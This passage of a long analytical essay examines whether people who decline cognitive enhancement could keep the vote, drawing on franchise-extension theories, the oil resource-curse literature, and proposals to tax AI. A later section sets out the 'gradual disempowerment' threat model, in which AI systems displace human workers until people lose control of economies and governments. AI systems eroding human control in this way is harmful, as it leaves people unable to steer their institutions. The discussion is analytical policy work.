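Measurable enhancement could remove some of these faults. All voters could take the same kind of test every few years, marked anonymously by computer. The UN disability committee's complaint that only disabled people face such tests would then be much weaker. But somebody would still have to choose the questions, and different people would pass a quiz on bond markets than a quiz on eviction law. A person with an excellent memory is also not necessarily a better judge of whether a war is worth fighting.

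Somebody would also have to choose the pass mark. Suppose 70 per cent of adults are unenhanced and average 100 on a perfectly accurate test, while the other 30 per cent are enhanced and average 130. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15.

| Pass mark | Unenhanced people who pass | Enhanced people who pass | Unenhanced share of the electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
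| No test | n/a | n/a | 70% |
| 85 | 84% | almost 100% | 66% |
| 100 | 50% | 98% | 54% |
| 115 | 16% | 84% | 31% |

Raising the pass mark from 100 to 115 would turn the unenhanced from a majority of voters into a minority, even if every answer were graded correctly. Whoever sets the pass mark can therefore decide which group governs.

Brennan has suggested letting an ordinary democratic vote define competence, since people may know what a good voter is like without being one. This would work as long as everyone took part in the decision. If only those who had passed could vote on the next pass mark, each increase would make the next easier to adopt and harder to reverse.

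### The unenhanced voter's position

A government that excluded unenhanced voters could make a better case than Louisiana did, because the difference in ability might be real. Black southerners could discredit the interpretation test by showing that teachers failed it and illiterate people passed. Unenhanced people might have no such evidence, and arguing that they were just as capable would fail if they weren't. They would do better to rely on Estlund's objection, or on what people stand to lose when they can't vote.

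Supporters of a competence test would also argue that decliners could pass it if they chose to accept enhancement. Cascio and Washington quote a historian's observation that an illiterate immigrant in New York or Massachusetts could win the vote by learning to read, while for a Black man in Alabama "education was beside the point". Decliners are closer to the immigrant, since they too could choose to qualify. But unlike learning to read, getting an implant requires surgery, so a state that made the vote depend on one would put heavy pressure on people to accept a medical procedure.

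American law permanently bans even fairly administered tests that require voters to show they can read, understand or interpret something, or that they know a particular subject. The ban might not cover a law that gave extra votes to everyone with a certain implant, because such a law would test nobody. But that law would conflict with the Supreme Court's principle, from the 1960s, that one person's vote should count as much as another's.

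Black southerners could not vote out literacy tests themselves. Congress ended the tests after years of protest by the people they excluded, and most members of Congress came from states where Black citizens could already vote. If enhanced people controlled both the state and national governments, unenhanced people who had lost the vote would have no such legislature to appeal to.

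## Why ruling groups gave others the vote

Workers in nineteenth-century Britain also had to ask a Parliament elected by other people for the vote. In 1830 at most 3 per cent of the English population could vote. Parliament enlarged the electorate in 1832, 1867 and 1884, although some members warned that poor voters would tax the rich. Historians and economists disagree about why. The answer matters to people who decline enhancement, because workers may have won the vote with something that unenhanced people will not have.

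*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the British elite extended the vote because of the threat of revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform bill, said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". But fear alone does not explain why his government offered votes, since it could have handed out money instead and kept its power.

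### Why the poor would not settle for money

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson divide society into a small, rich ruling elite and a poor majority. The elite receives a share θ of all income, and the poor receive the remaining 1 − θ. The poor can revolt and take everything, but a revolt destroys a share μ of the economy and leaves them 1 − μ. The poor therefore gain from revolting when θ is greater than μ.

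Suppose a hundred people earn $9 million a year between them, and the ten richest receive 60 per cent of it, so θ is 0.6. An uprising would destroy 40 per cent of the economy, so μ is 0.4. The poor would gain from revolt, and the elite has to do something to prevent it. It could tax everyone's income at 50 per cent and pay the money back in equal shares of $45,000. (The example ignores any damage the tax does to the economy.)

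| What happens | Each poor person gets | Each rich person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $40,000 | $540,000 |
| The poor revolt | $60,000 | Nothing |
| The elite taxes and shares out half of all income | $65,000 | $315,000 |
| The elite represses the poor, which costs everyone 10% of income | $36,000 | $486,000 |

The tax would satisfy the poor if they could count on it. But they can threaten revolt only for a while, perhaps during a slump or after a lost war, and once they have gone back to work, the elite can abolish the tax. The promise is hard to believe because the elite will later have the power and a reason to break it, which is known as a commitment problem. If the poor think the elite will keep its word with probability p, the promise is worth $40,000 + p × $25,000 to each of them. That is at least as much as the $60,000 from revolt only if p is 0.8 or higher.

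Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, because they are the majority and can set the tax themselves after the protests end. The elite loses by this, and it will choose repression if that costs little enough, which in the example means less than about 42 per cent of its income. So the poor get the vote only if they would gain from revolt, they distrust the elite's promises, and repression is expensive.

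A stronger movement can be less likely to win the vote. If the poor could threaten revolt every year, the elite would have to keep its promises to them, so it could buy them off without sharing power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this argument to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state before it became a democracy. German men could vote, but landlords controlled voting in the countryside and the parliament could not appoint ministers.

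Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later posted a correction to their article. *Lectures 8 and 9. Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (Acemoglu 2024) describes a middle range of μ in which the elite extends the vote in some crises but not others, and revolution sometimes breaks out. If the poor felt sure of getting the vote in the next crisis, they would accept money in this one, and the elite would be tempted to put off reform again.

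Organising a revolt is also difficult because people can benefit from a successful revolution without risking their lives in it. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how the Viet Minh, the communist-led independence movement in Vietnam, dealt with this by giving land to peasants who cooperated, even though the communists wanted collective farms. They treat the difficulty of organising as part of μ, so anything that keeps the poor from organising makes the elite safer.

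### What the Swing riots did to the 1831 election

On 3 August 1830, farm labourers began to riot at Sevenoaks in Kent. Over the following months, labourers across southern England burned haystacks, extorted money from farmers and smashed the threshing machines that were replacing them. Landowners received threatening letters signed with the name of an imaginary Captain Swing. In March 1831 the House of Commons backed Grey's reform bill by 302 votes to 301. Grey wanted a safer majority, and the election that followed was in effect a referendum on reform, with his Whig party in favour and most Tories against.

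In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) used this timing to test whether fear of revolt won support for reform. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many were within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies. The average was 9.5. They asked whether the Whigs and their Radical allies did better in 1831 where there had been more riots, allowing for earlier election results, the local economy and electoral corruption. Nationally, the reformers' share of seats rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831.

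Each additional riot nearby raised the reformers' share by 0.47 percentage points. For a constituency with the average number of riots nearby, that comes to about 4.5 points. This is a third of the national rise, although Aidt and Franck put the proportion at about half. They found a larger effect when they matched similar constituencies. The reformers' share was about 14 points higher in those with at least two riots nearby than in those with one or none.

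Labourers may have rioted more in places that were already turning to the Whigs. To rule this out, Aidt and Franck used the fact that the riots had spread along the roads from Sevenoaks. Places further away had fewer riots, and each extra day's walk from Sevenoaks lowered the reformers' share by 2.6 points. This method gives an estimated effect of about 2.5 points per riot, which would account for more than the whole national swing. The estimate also becomes less reliable when they control for latitude and longitude, because distance from Sevenoaks then adds little information.

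The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the timing is good evidence that it was real. The riots do not predict how constituencies voted in 1826, 1830 or 1835, and riots 50 to 75 km away made no clear difference in 1831. Voters seem to have responded to violence they had seen or heard about from neighbours.

The rioters did not get the vote. The government sent troops against them, and the 1832 act mainly enfranchised people with property, such as town householders whose homes were worth at least £10 a year. Farm labourers had to wait until 1884. In the simplest version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, such a reform should not work, because it leaves the poor unable to set taxes. The reform makes more sense if the elite wanted to win over people who might have led a revolution. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters hoped a limited reform would separate radical politicians from the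 poor. Unenhanced people who frightened the enhanced might likewise win concessions for their more influential allies and get nothing themselves.

Whig leaders had also wanted parliamentary reform long before the riots, so fear helps to explain how they got their majority but not why they wrote the bill. Aidt and Franck found in an earlier study, *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, that the 1832 reform also had some popular support.

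Workers gained more directly in 1867. A slump had caused hardship, and in July 1866 a crowd demanding reform rioted in London's Hyde Park. The act that followed increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million and made workers the majority in every urban constituency. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution also led to reform elsewhere in Europe and in Africa.

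### Voters who wanted better government

*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) argues that existing voters could have reason to extend the vote even if the people without it had no power. Many existing voters, it argues, were unhappy with politicians who spent public money on favours, and a larger electorate made favours a less effective way to win.

Suppose a town has 100 voters, 30 of them undecided, and £10,000 to spend. A politician can give each undecided voter £333. The same money would pay for clean water worth £150 to each resident, but the undecided voters prefer the cash, so the politician offers that and the other 70 voters get nothing. Then 900 more residents get the vote, and 30 per cent of the 1,000 voters are undecided. The £10,000 would now give each undecided voter only £33, so the politician does better by promising water. The 70 original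 voters who got nothing before are better off, and there are enough of them to pass the reform that extends the vote.

British cities badly needed clean water. In the 1830s, life expectancy in the large provincial cities was only 29, and cholera killed 32,000 people in England in 1831 and 1832. Epidemics spread from poor districts to rich ones, so wealthy people could not escape them. Between 1790 and 1890, local government's share of public spending rose from 17 to 41 per cent, and much of the increase went on sewers, filtered water and paved roads.

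Poor relief, however, fell from 2 per cent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century. This fits poorly with the threat model, in which the poor want the vote to tax the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that taxes later rose, from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, and that the government introduced pensions and health and unemployment insurance between 1906 and 1914. The delay in redistribution fits their theory better if the reforms of 1867 and 1884 mattered most, since few workers could vote before then. Better schooling fits both explanations, because it helped poor children and gave employers more capable workers.

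Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear of revolution may have mattered too. Their model better explains what governments spent money on, but not why rural riots changed votes in nearby market towns. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* offers a related account of the 1832 reform, in which the Whigs mainly wanted to constrain the executive. It is one of a group of theories in which elites share the vote when they cannot get something valuable on their own.

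Party competition is another possible explanation, especially for 1867. In 1866 the Conservatives and some Liberals defeated a Liberal reform bill. Benjamin Disraeli, who led the Conservatives in the Commons, then won support for a more radical one, perhaps hoping that grateful workers would vote for him. If so, he miscalculated, because his party lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson also point out that the 1867 act enlarged the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns but only 45 per cent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strongest. They think both parties saw reform as inevitable and wanted to control its details, in which case party competition shaped the reform but did not cause it. Disraeli, for example, limited how many seats moved from the counties to the towns.

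### Mass armies

Many countries became democracies just after a war. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this happens because elites fear revolt, since a mass army gives ordinary men weapons and organisation until it disbands. Germany's elite conceded democracy at the end of the First World War, when army units were in revolt and the economy was collapsing.

Governments also need soldiers to fight willingly, and people may fight harder for a country in which they have a say. The economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni have developed this explanation, in which soldiers earn the vote by being useful, even if nobody fears them.

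Sweden's experience supports the threat explanation. The country stayed out of the First World War, but its Conservatives gave way on democratic reform in 1918, after an economic crisis, workers' protests and the revolutions in Russia and Germany. Military service has not always been enough to win the vote. Black southerners served in both world wars while literacy tests and other rules kept most of them from voting.

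Whichever explanation is right, unenhanced people would lose this source of influence if armies stopped needing them. A government that relied on enhanced soldiers or autonomous weapons would not need to win the loyalty of unenhanced people, and they would not come home from war armed and organised.

### Women's suffrage

Women's suffrage is a good test of the threat model, because few of the women who campaigned for it could have started a revolution. Most British women over 30 got the vote in 1918, and women got it on the same terms as men in 1928. Militant suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, and one of their leaders, Emmeline Pankhurst, said Parliament "never grants reform unless it is terrorised". But Acemoglu and Robinson do not think these attacks posed a serious threat of revolution, and they attribute women's suffrage mainly to changes in social values.

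They argue that this is consistent with their theory because women belonged to every class, so giving them the vote would not move much money from rich to poor, and the elite had less reason to resist. This is plausible, but it means the threat model explains only reforms that would cost the elite a lot.

The other self-interested explanations are not much stronger. French women worked through the First World War but could not vote until 1945, which weakens the common claim that British women earned the vote through their war work. In Switzerland, male voters rejected women's suffrage in 1959 and accepted it in 1971. Nobody was threatening revolution in either year, so it seems that enough men had simply changed their minds.

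Unenhanced people could hope for a similar change of mind, but two differences make it less likely. Most men lived with mothers, wives or daughters who could argue with them, whereas enhanced people might live apart from decliners. Sharing the vote with women also cost most men little money, but in the hundred-clause loan example, each enhanced borrower would lose $560 if unenhanced voters banned the loan.

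### How automated policing would change the model

Acemoglu and Robinson's model can be applied to automated policing, though they did not have it in mind. Suppose software identifies organisers before they can gather a crowd, and machines guard everything worth seizing. The poor would then lose 90 per cent of the economy in an uprising, so μ would be 0.9. Each poor person would get $10,000 from revolt, compared with $40,000 now. The elite would not need to offer them the vote, or even a temporary tax.

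Automation could also make repression cheaper and more reliable. Governments have to pay soldiers, and soldiers may refuse to fire on their neighbours. When Romania's government used the army against demonstrators in December 1989, the army changed sides. If machines reduced the cost of repression from 50 to 5 per cent of income, the elite in the example would choose repression over democracy.

If μ is 0.9, revolt is unattractive to the poor only while the elite's share of income is below 90 per cent. If automation raised that share to 95 per cent, each poor person would have $5,000 without an uprising and $10,000 after one. Revolt would then become attractive again, but the elite could still prevent it if repression were cheap.

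Enhancement could make revolt unprofitable even without better policing. Acemoglu and Robinson note that some assets, such as people's skills, are harder to seize than others. Suppose two-thirds of the elite's income comes from enhanced abilities, and enhanced people flee or stop working when an uprising begins. Total income then falls by 40 per cent before any fighting. If the fighting destroys 40 per cent of what remains, each poor person ends up with $36,000, less than before.

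These calculations assume that people revolt only when they expect to gain from it. Angry people sometimes fight even when they expect to end up worse off, and a small group could sabotage power lines or data centres without hoping to take them over. The enhanced might make concessions to prevent this. But they might also respond with more surveillance, especially if the group was too small to disrupt much.

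### What unenhanced people could expect

The explanations make different predictions about whether an enhanced elite would give the vote to unenhanced people who could not threaten revolt, were of no use as soldiers and would not change the result of an election.

| Why elites share the vote | Prediction for unenhanced people |
|---|---|
| To prevent revolution | They would not get the vote |
| To get better public services | They might get it, if the elite needed a larger electorate to stop politicians buying votes |
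| To win elections | Neither party would have a reason to help them |
| To recruit willing soldiers | They would not get it |
| Because the elite's values change | They might get it, but perhaps after a long wait |

Lizzeri and Persico's model is the only explanation based on self-interest that offers much hope to people who decline enhancement. But it depends on rich and poor wanting the same public services, as they did when cholera could kill both. If enhanced people were immune to common diseases and had private supplies of water and power, they would have less reason to care how the government provided these things. They could also enlarge the electorate by adding other enhanced people.

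Unenhanced people would have better prospects if they could still swing elections. If they made up a fifth of the electorate and enhanced voters were evenly divided between two parties, both parties would have to compete for unenhanced votes. Slightly enhanced people might also want them as allies against the most enhanced. Acemoglu and Robinson consider a similar theory, in which the middle classes give the poor the vote so that together they can tax the rich. They find little evidence for it in Britain, where middle-class politicians feared that the poor would tax them too.

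### Whether a vote is harder to remove than to refuse

Nearly all adults in democracies are unenhanced and already have the vote, so an enhanced elite would have to take it away. In the numerical example, ending democracy would raise each rich person's income from $315,000 to $540,000 before costs, so the rich would gain if it cost them less than about 42 per cent of income. The limit is the same for using repression to refuse the vote in the first place.

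In practice, taking away the vote is usually harder. Acemoglu and Robinson observe that after 1867 British parties set up local clubs and national networks of organisers to reach the new voters. The people who ran these had a reason to defend democracy, since the clubs and networks would have lost their purpose without it. The networks also made it easier to organise resistance. Politicians who depend on a group's votes also have a reason to protect that group's right to vote.

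But these defences can fail. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848 and two years later took the vote away from 2.8 million men, who had had little time to organise. Black men in Louisiana had held the vote for thirty years by 1898, but that did not protect them once their opponents controlled the state and the federal government no longer stepped in.

Unenhanced people are in a stronger position now than British workers were, because they are the majority and employers and armies still need them. If these advantages are temporary, unenhanced people face the same commitment problem as the poor in the model. An enhanced majority could promise to respect their rights and break the promise once it no longer needed them. A constitutional rule that nobody could reduce unenhanced people's voting rights without their consent would make the promise more believable, because it would leave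 them with some power of their own. They would still need courts and police willing to enforce the rule. An ordinary law would not solve the problem, because the same majority could repeal it.

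## Oil states and what happens when a government does not need its people's work

A government funded by taxes on work needs people to have jobs, earn well and pay their taxes, so workers have some bargaining power even if they never riot. A rentier state gets most of its money from a resource such as oil, and needs only the few people who pump and ship it. Political scientists have debated for fifty years whether rulers in that position still give their people a say. Since 2025, several writers on AI have argued that automation will put every government in the same position.

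### Why oil money might weaken citizens

Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran in 1970, observed that a government with large payments from abroad could grow without taxing its citizens. It could then afford to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that later writers condensed this into "no representation without taxation", reversing the slogan of the American Revolution.

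*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) distinguishes several ways oil could help an authoritarian ruler. People who pay little tax may demand less accountability, and generous public spending may keep them content. The ruler can also pay for more police and soldiers. A country can also get rich from oil without the social and cultural changes that usually accompany growth and tend to produce democracy.

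The argument about tax comes from early modern England and France, where kings who wanted more revenue faced demands for representation. The reverse seems to have happened in Kuwait and Qatar, where the political scientist Jill Crystal found that rulers became less accountable to the merchants after the discovery of oil. But John Waterbury, another specialist on the region, saw little evidence that taxation had ever led to democracy in the Middle East. Heavy taxes had caused revolts there, especially in the countryside, but had not produced parliaments.

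### Whether oil prevents democracy

Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, accounting for other explanations such as income and the influence of Islam. He concluded that oil and mineral wealth tended to make states less democratic, and not only in the Middle East.

Comparing different countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in much more than oil. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) therefore compared countries with themselves over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. As resource income rose in 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, democracy seemed to decline in eight and improve in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. A statistical model covering 163 countries also gave no sign that oil harmed democracy.

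Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and made two objections. One is that Haber and Menaldo's country histories lacked a control group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other states did so much faster, so oil could have held them back.

The other objection is that for most of the period, governments did not get the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a few Western companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Then governments renegotiated contracts and seized the companies' assets. Andersen and Ross cite one estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. The effect appears only after that change, as it should if oil protects rulers by paying for their governments.

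| Years | Yearly chance of becoming a democracy, countries without significant oil | Yearly chance, oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

Here an oil producer is a country with oil income above $100 a person. At the later rates, a dictatorship without oil had a 56 per cent chance of becoming a democracy within 22 years (1 − 0.963²²), compared with 29 per cent for one with oil. For producers with oil income above $500 a person, the yearly chance of becoming a democracy was 0.74 per cent.

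Oil still explains only a small part of what happened. Andersen and Ross estimate that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 to 4.7 points out of 100 over five years, depending on whether they date the change to 1980 or 1984. Within authoritarian oil producers, oil accounts for about 4.5 per cent of the variation in the scores.

Other researchers doubt that oil generally hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy and civil liberty. Smith and Waldner think that oil has done political harm almost only in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula and may have helped democracy elsewhere. Mexico and Indonesia became democracies while they were major oil producers. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Latin American dictatorships with oil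 were more likely to democratise than those without it. However, in his review *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross still judged that there was robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

Andersen and Ross note that in other studies, oil income helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on democracies. This is reassuring for people who already have the vote. Rulers who don't need taxpayers may be slower to share power, but it does not follow that existing voters will lose their share of it.

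### Norway, Alaska and the Gulf

Norway is the usual example of an oil country that stayed democratic. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on AI and economic power, puts the country's oil fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press.

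Norway has always needed its people's work. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of its government's revenue, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, by Drago and Laine's figures. Norwegians still pay for much of their government, so their experience cannot show what happens to a democracy whose citizens contribute almost nothing.

Alaska pays oil money directly to its residents. Voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received an equal yearly dividend. When oil revenue fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 payment by about half, to roughly $1,000, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Alaska's constitution protects the money in the fund, but legislators decide each year how much to pay out. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, yet legislators repeatedly approved less because they also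 had to pay for schools and other services. Alaskans could vote out the people who cut their payments, but owning the oil together did not guarantee them any particular sum.

The World Bank classes Saudi Arabia and Oman as high-income countries. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) is therefore wrong to include them with Venezuela among countries where most citizens live in "abject poverty". Drago and Laine quote figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog showing that child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle East average was 32.

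Saudis and Omanis lack political power. They cannot vote their rulers out, and both countries ban political parties. Kuwaitis had more influence through an elected parliament, but in May 2024 the emir suspended it for up to four years. People in the Gulf can be healthy, educated and well housed while having little say in how their country is run. If AI made everyone rich, people who declined enhancement could be in the same position, and income and health statistics would not measure their loss of political power.

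Oil wealth doesn't guarantee people a comfortable life either. Equatorial Guinea had about as much resource income per person as Oman, slightly over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Yet its child death rate fell only from 263 per thousand in 1971 to 109 in 2010, and most of its people stayed very poor while the president's circle took the money. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend more on the public when they feel threatened. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a Marxist rebellion. In 2011, as protests spread across the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of new spending. If automated policing removed such threats, rulers would have less reason to be generous.

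The Gulf also shows that useful work does not always bring political standing. Foreigners hold most private-sector jobs there, but they have fewer rights than the citizens who live partly on oil money. An employer can replace a foreign worker, and the government can deport one who organises a strike.

### How AI could make every country a rentier state

Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten an organisation's hold on power, by voting or other means. Good schools, roads and courts benefit a government that taxes work, because they make its citizens more productive. Companies pay high wages and offer free meals to attract the staff they need. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, these investments will stop paying for themselves, and governments and companies will make fewer of them. Drago and Laine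 call this the intelligence curse.

Drago and Laine expect AI to cause a stronger version of the resource curse than oil does. An oil state still needs people as soldiers and officials, and it has a reason to develop other industries because its oil may run out. AI could do the soldiers' and officials' jobs too, and it will not run out. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Drago and Laine think the curse will have begun if that share approaches the share that oil supplies in Norway or Saudi Arabia.

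Drago and Laine go too far in answering the common reply that parents will always want human teachers. They say parents may want them, but no government will have an incentive to pay for them. In a democracy, parents can vote for a party that funds schools, whether or not schools raise tax revenue. Oman also cut child deaths drastically without depending on the future taxes of the children it saved. Lost revenue removes one reason to spend on people, and how much that matters depends on which other reasons remain.

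### What a general strike would cost

Suppose a government collects $10 billion a month, and workers call a general strike to demand $3 billion for hospitals.

| | 60% of revenue comes from work | 5% of revenue comes from work |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost in each month of the strike | $6 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Time until the strike costs more than the demand | Two weeks | Six months |

When workers strike, a government that depends on their work would save money by giving in after two weeks. A government funded by oil can wait six months, and few families can live that long without wages.

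Suppose the second government also pays its citizens a dividend totaling $4 billion a month, and stops paying it during the strike. Each month the strike continues, the government loses $0.5 billion in taxes but saves the $4 billion its citizens depend on, leaving it $3.5 billion better off.

The example includes only lost taxes, but some strikes do other damage. In 1978, striking Iranian oil workers cut off much of the shah's income, which helped to bring him down a few months later. He had no strong class of supporters because oil money had let him rule without one. A few thousand people can therefore have great power in a rentier state if it cannot replace them. In an automated economy, technicians at power stations and data centres might have similar power until robots can do their jobs too.

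### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human workers. AI could remove that dependence without any machine rebelling or any politician planning it, if each company or ministry simply chose the cheaper and better option.

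Wages make up about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so businesses mostly make things that people want. If AI takes over the work, people lose their wages and their spending has less influence on what businesses produce. Kulveit and colleagues write that people might then grow richer while controlling a shrinking part of the economy, or that companies running AI might outbid them for land and energy until people could not afford necessities.

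Culture has depended on people too. Beliefs that badly harmed the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss ideas, so a harmful ideology might one day spread without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to need AI to take part in some areas of culture, much as they need lawyers to deal with the courts. This would most directly affect people who decline AI assistance, because they could be excluded from public life without any law against them.

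Governments need people to pay taxes, provide security and administer the law. The strike example shows how workers could lose power if they no longer provided tax revenue. Autonomous weapons and surveillance software might carry out orders that soldiers and police could refuse. Officials and judges use some discretion in applying the law, and citizens can usually learn what a law requires. If AI systems draft and interpret legislation, it could become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI.

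These changes could also reinforce one another. A company that profits from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, then use the resulting laws and attitudes to automate more. Taxing the company and sharing out the proceeds would protect people's incomes, but it would make them dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Nobody has observed a country that needs almost none of its people's work, so much of this is extrapolation. Oil states are the nearest example, and researchers still disagree about what oil does to politics. The Gulf monarchies were also not democracies before they found oil. Citizens of today's democracies would start with votes, courts, parties and a free press, and would have some time to use them before AI replaced most workers.

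People would also have AI of their own. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected in 2025 that gradual disempowerment seems unlikely if developers can cheaply make each AI system faithful to its user. People could then ask their assistants whether they were losing control and what to do about it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates to represent people's interests, but they do not think faithful assistants are enough. A company's assistants would be just as faithful to the company, which could afford better ones, and a citizen who understood a harmful trend might still be unable to stop it. People who refuse AI assistance would lack this protection unless someone they trusted used an assistant for them.

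Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that people could lose control permanently while remaining prosperous, but point out that handing decisions to AI does not by itself amount to disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace a system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. For example, a town that lets software set its bus timetable has lost little if the council can switch back next month, but much more if it has dismissed everyone who knew how to write a timetable.

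### Whether enhanced people would keep their bargaining power

Enhanced people might resemble the Iranian oil workers, a small group that others could not do without. How long that lasted would depend on how quickly AI improved. Suppose an AI system can do an hour of an ordinary bookkeeper's work for $20. No employer has a financial reason to pay her more than $20 an hour. An enhanced bookkeeper who works four times as fast can earn up to $80. If the price of the AI halves every year, her limit falls to $40 after one year and $20 after two, which is where the ordinary bookkeeper started. Someone ten times as fast would reach the same point after about three years and four months. (In general, a person who is *k* times as productive gains log₂*k* halvings.)

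This assumes that AI replaces enhanced people, but for a while it may make them more useful instead. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first, because people are still needed for the tasks that AI cannot do, and then collapse before automation is complete. Enhanced people would probably do best during the rise, since they could take on the hardest remaining tasks.

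A period in which employers and governments still needed enhanced people but not unenhanced ones could be dangerous for those who had declined enhancement, because the enhanced could write rules that favoured themselves. Once AI had overtaken both groups, enhanced people would lose their economic advantage and might want allies. Decliners would do better to seek an alliance early, while they still had votes to offer and the enhanced could see their own jobs at risk.

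Enhanced people might keep some jobs, such as judging court cases or inspecting AI systems, because the law required a human to do them. Inspectors are more useful if they can follow a machine's reasoning. But they would hold their jobs because of a law, and legislators could also reserve some of these jobs for unenhanced people.

### Taxing AI

Governments will need new sources of money if wages fall. Irwin and colleagues reproduce a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the largest share of national income that a government can raise by taxing work:

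(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work people give up as taxes rise. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of national income when owners receive 40 per cent of that income, but only 5 per cent when they receive 95 per cent.

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and produces. AI companies usually charge by the token. With a 10 per cent tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token count. If they could not verify it from outside, they would apply an average rate and, as a last resort, inspect the model's workings. The customer's country would get the tax, so countries without AI companies of their own would benefit too.

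To avoid discouraging investment, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers and exempt sales between businesses. This leaves a large gap, because a business that replaced its bookkeeper with accounting software would pay no tax on the software, while a student using a chatbot would pay. They also acknowledge that the tax might discourage innovation, that countries with powerful AI industries could block it, and that people who run models on their own machines are hard to tax.

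A token tax could pay for pensions and hospitals, but it would not restore workers' bargaining power. Suppose the government gives a woman $1,000 a month and she spends $100 of it on AI services, which brings in $10 of token tax. If she boycotts AI in protest, the government loses $10 a month, but it can punish her by withholding $1,000. Irwin and colleagues sensibly want legislators to act before governments lose their incentive to care about citizens, but a later legislature could still spend the revenue on something else.

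Competition between countries is another difficulty. Kulveit and colleagues regard taxes and limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because a country that gives up some of the benefits of AI to protect its people may fall behind one that does not. Drago and Laine make the same point about a basic income paid for by taxing AI companies. An international minimum tax would help, but the countries with the most to gain from staying out would have to join.

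### Dividends and ownership

A government could instead own part of the AI industry and share the profits, as Norway and Alaska do with oil. Citizens would then have a claim on the profits even if nobody needed their work. But Norwegians control their fund by electing the parliament that oversees it, and Alaskans can lose part of their dividend in any year's budget. A public fund therefore depends on the political power it is supposed to replace. Voters could make the fund safer while they still have that power by writing the dividend formula into the constitution and requiring a referendum to change it.

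Personal shares would be harder for a legislature to redirect. Writers on AI disagree about whether such shares would also bring power. Drago and Laine expect people who own a great deal when AI replaces workers to keep a permanent advantage, because money will buy unlimited skilled labour. They suggest that someone might one day be powerful because an uncle once worked at OpenAI. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's counterargument that England's landed aristocrats held most of the wealth when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

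The aristocrats' wealth was in land, while the growth was in factories. A modern investor can avoid that mistake by owning a small part of every large company, but she could still lose influence. Suppose AI makes investments grow by 20 per cent a year, and a retired woman spends 4 per cent of her savings at the start of each year. After twenty years she is 17 times as rich, but investors who spent almost nothing are 38 times as rich, so her wealth has fallen by 56 per cent relative to theirs. She would live very well but have less than half her former influence over anything decided by money.

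Most people also own too little. Drago and Laine quote one forecaster's guess that there is a one-in-three chance wages will fall below subsistence level before 2045. A family that rents its home and has no savings would need a share of the new wealth before that happened, and securing that share would itself require political power.

### Whether property laws would still protect people

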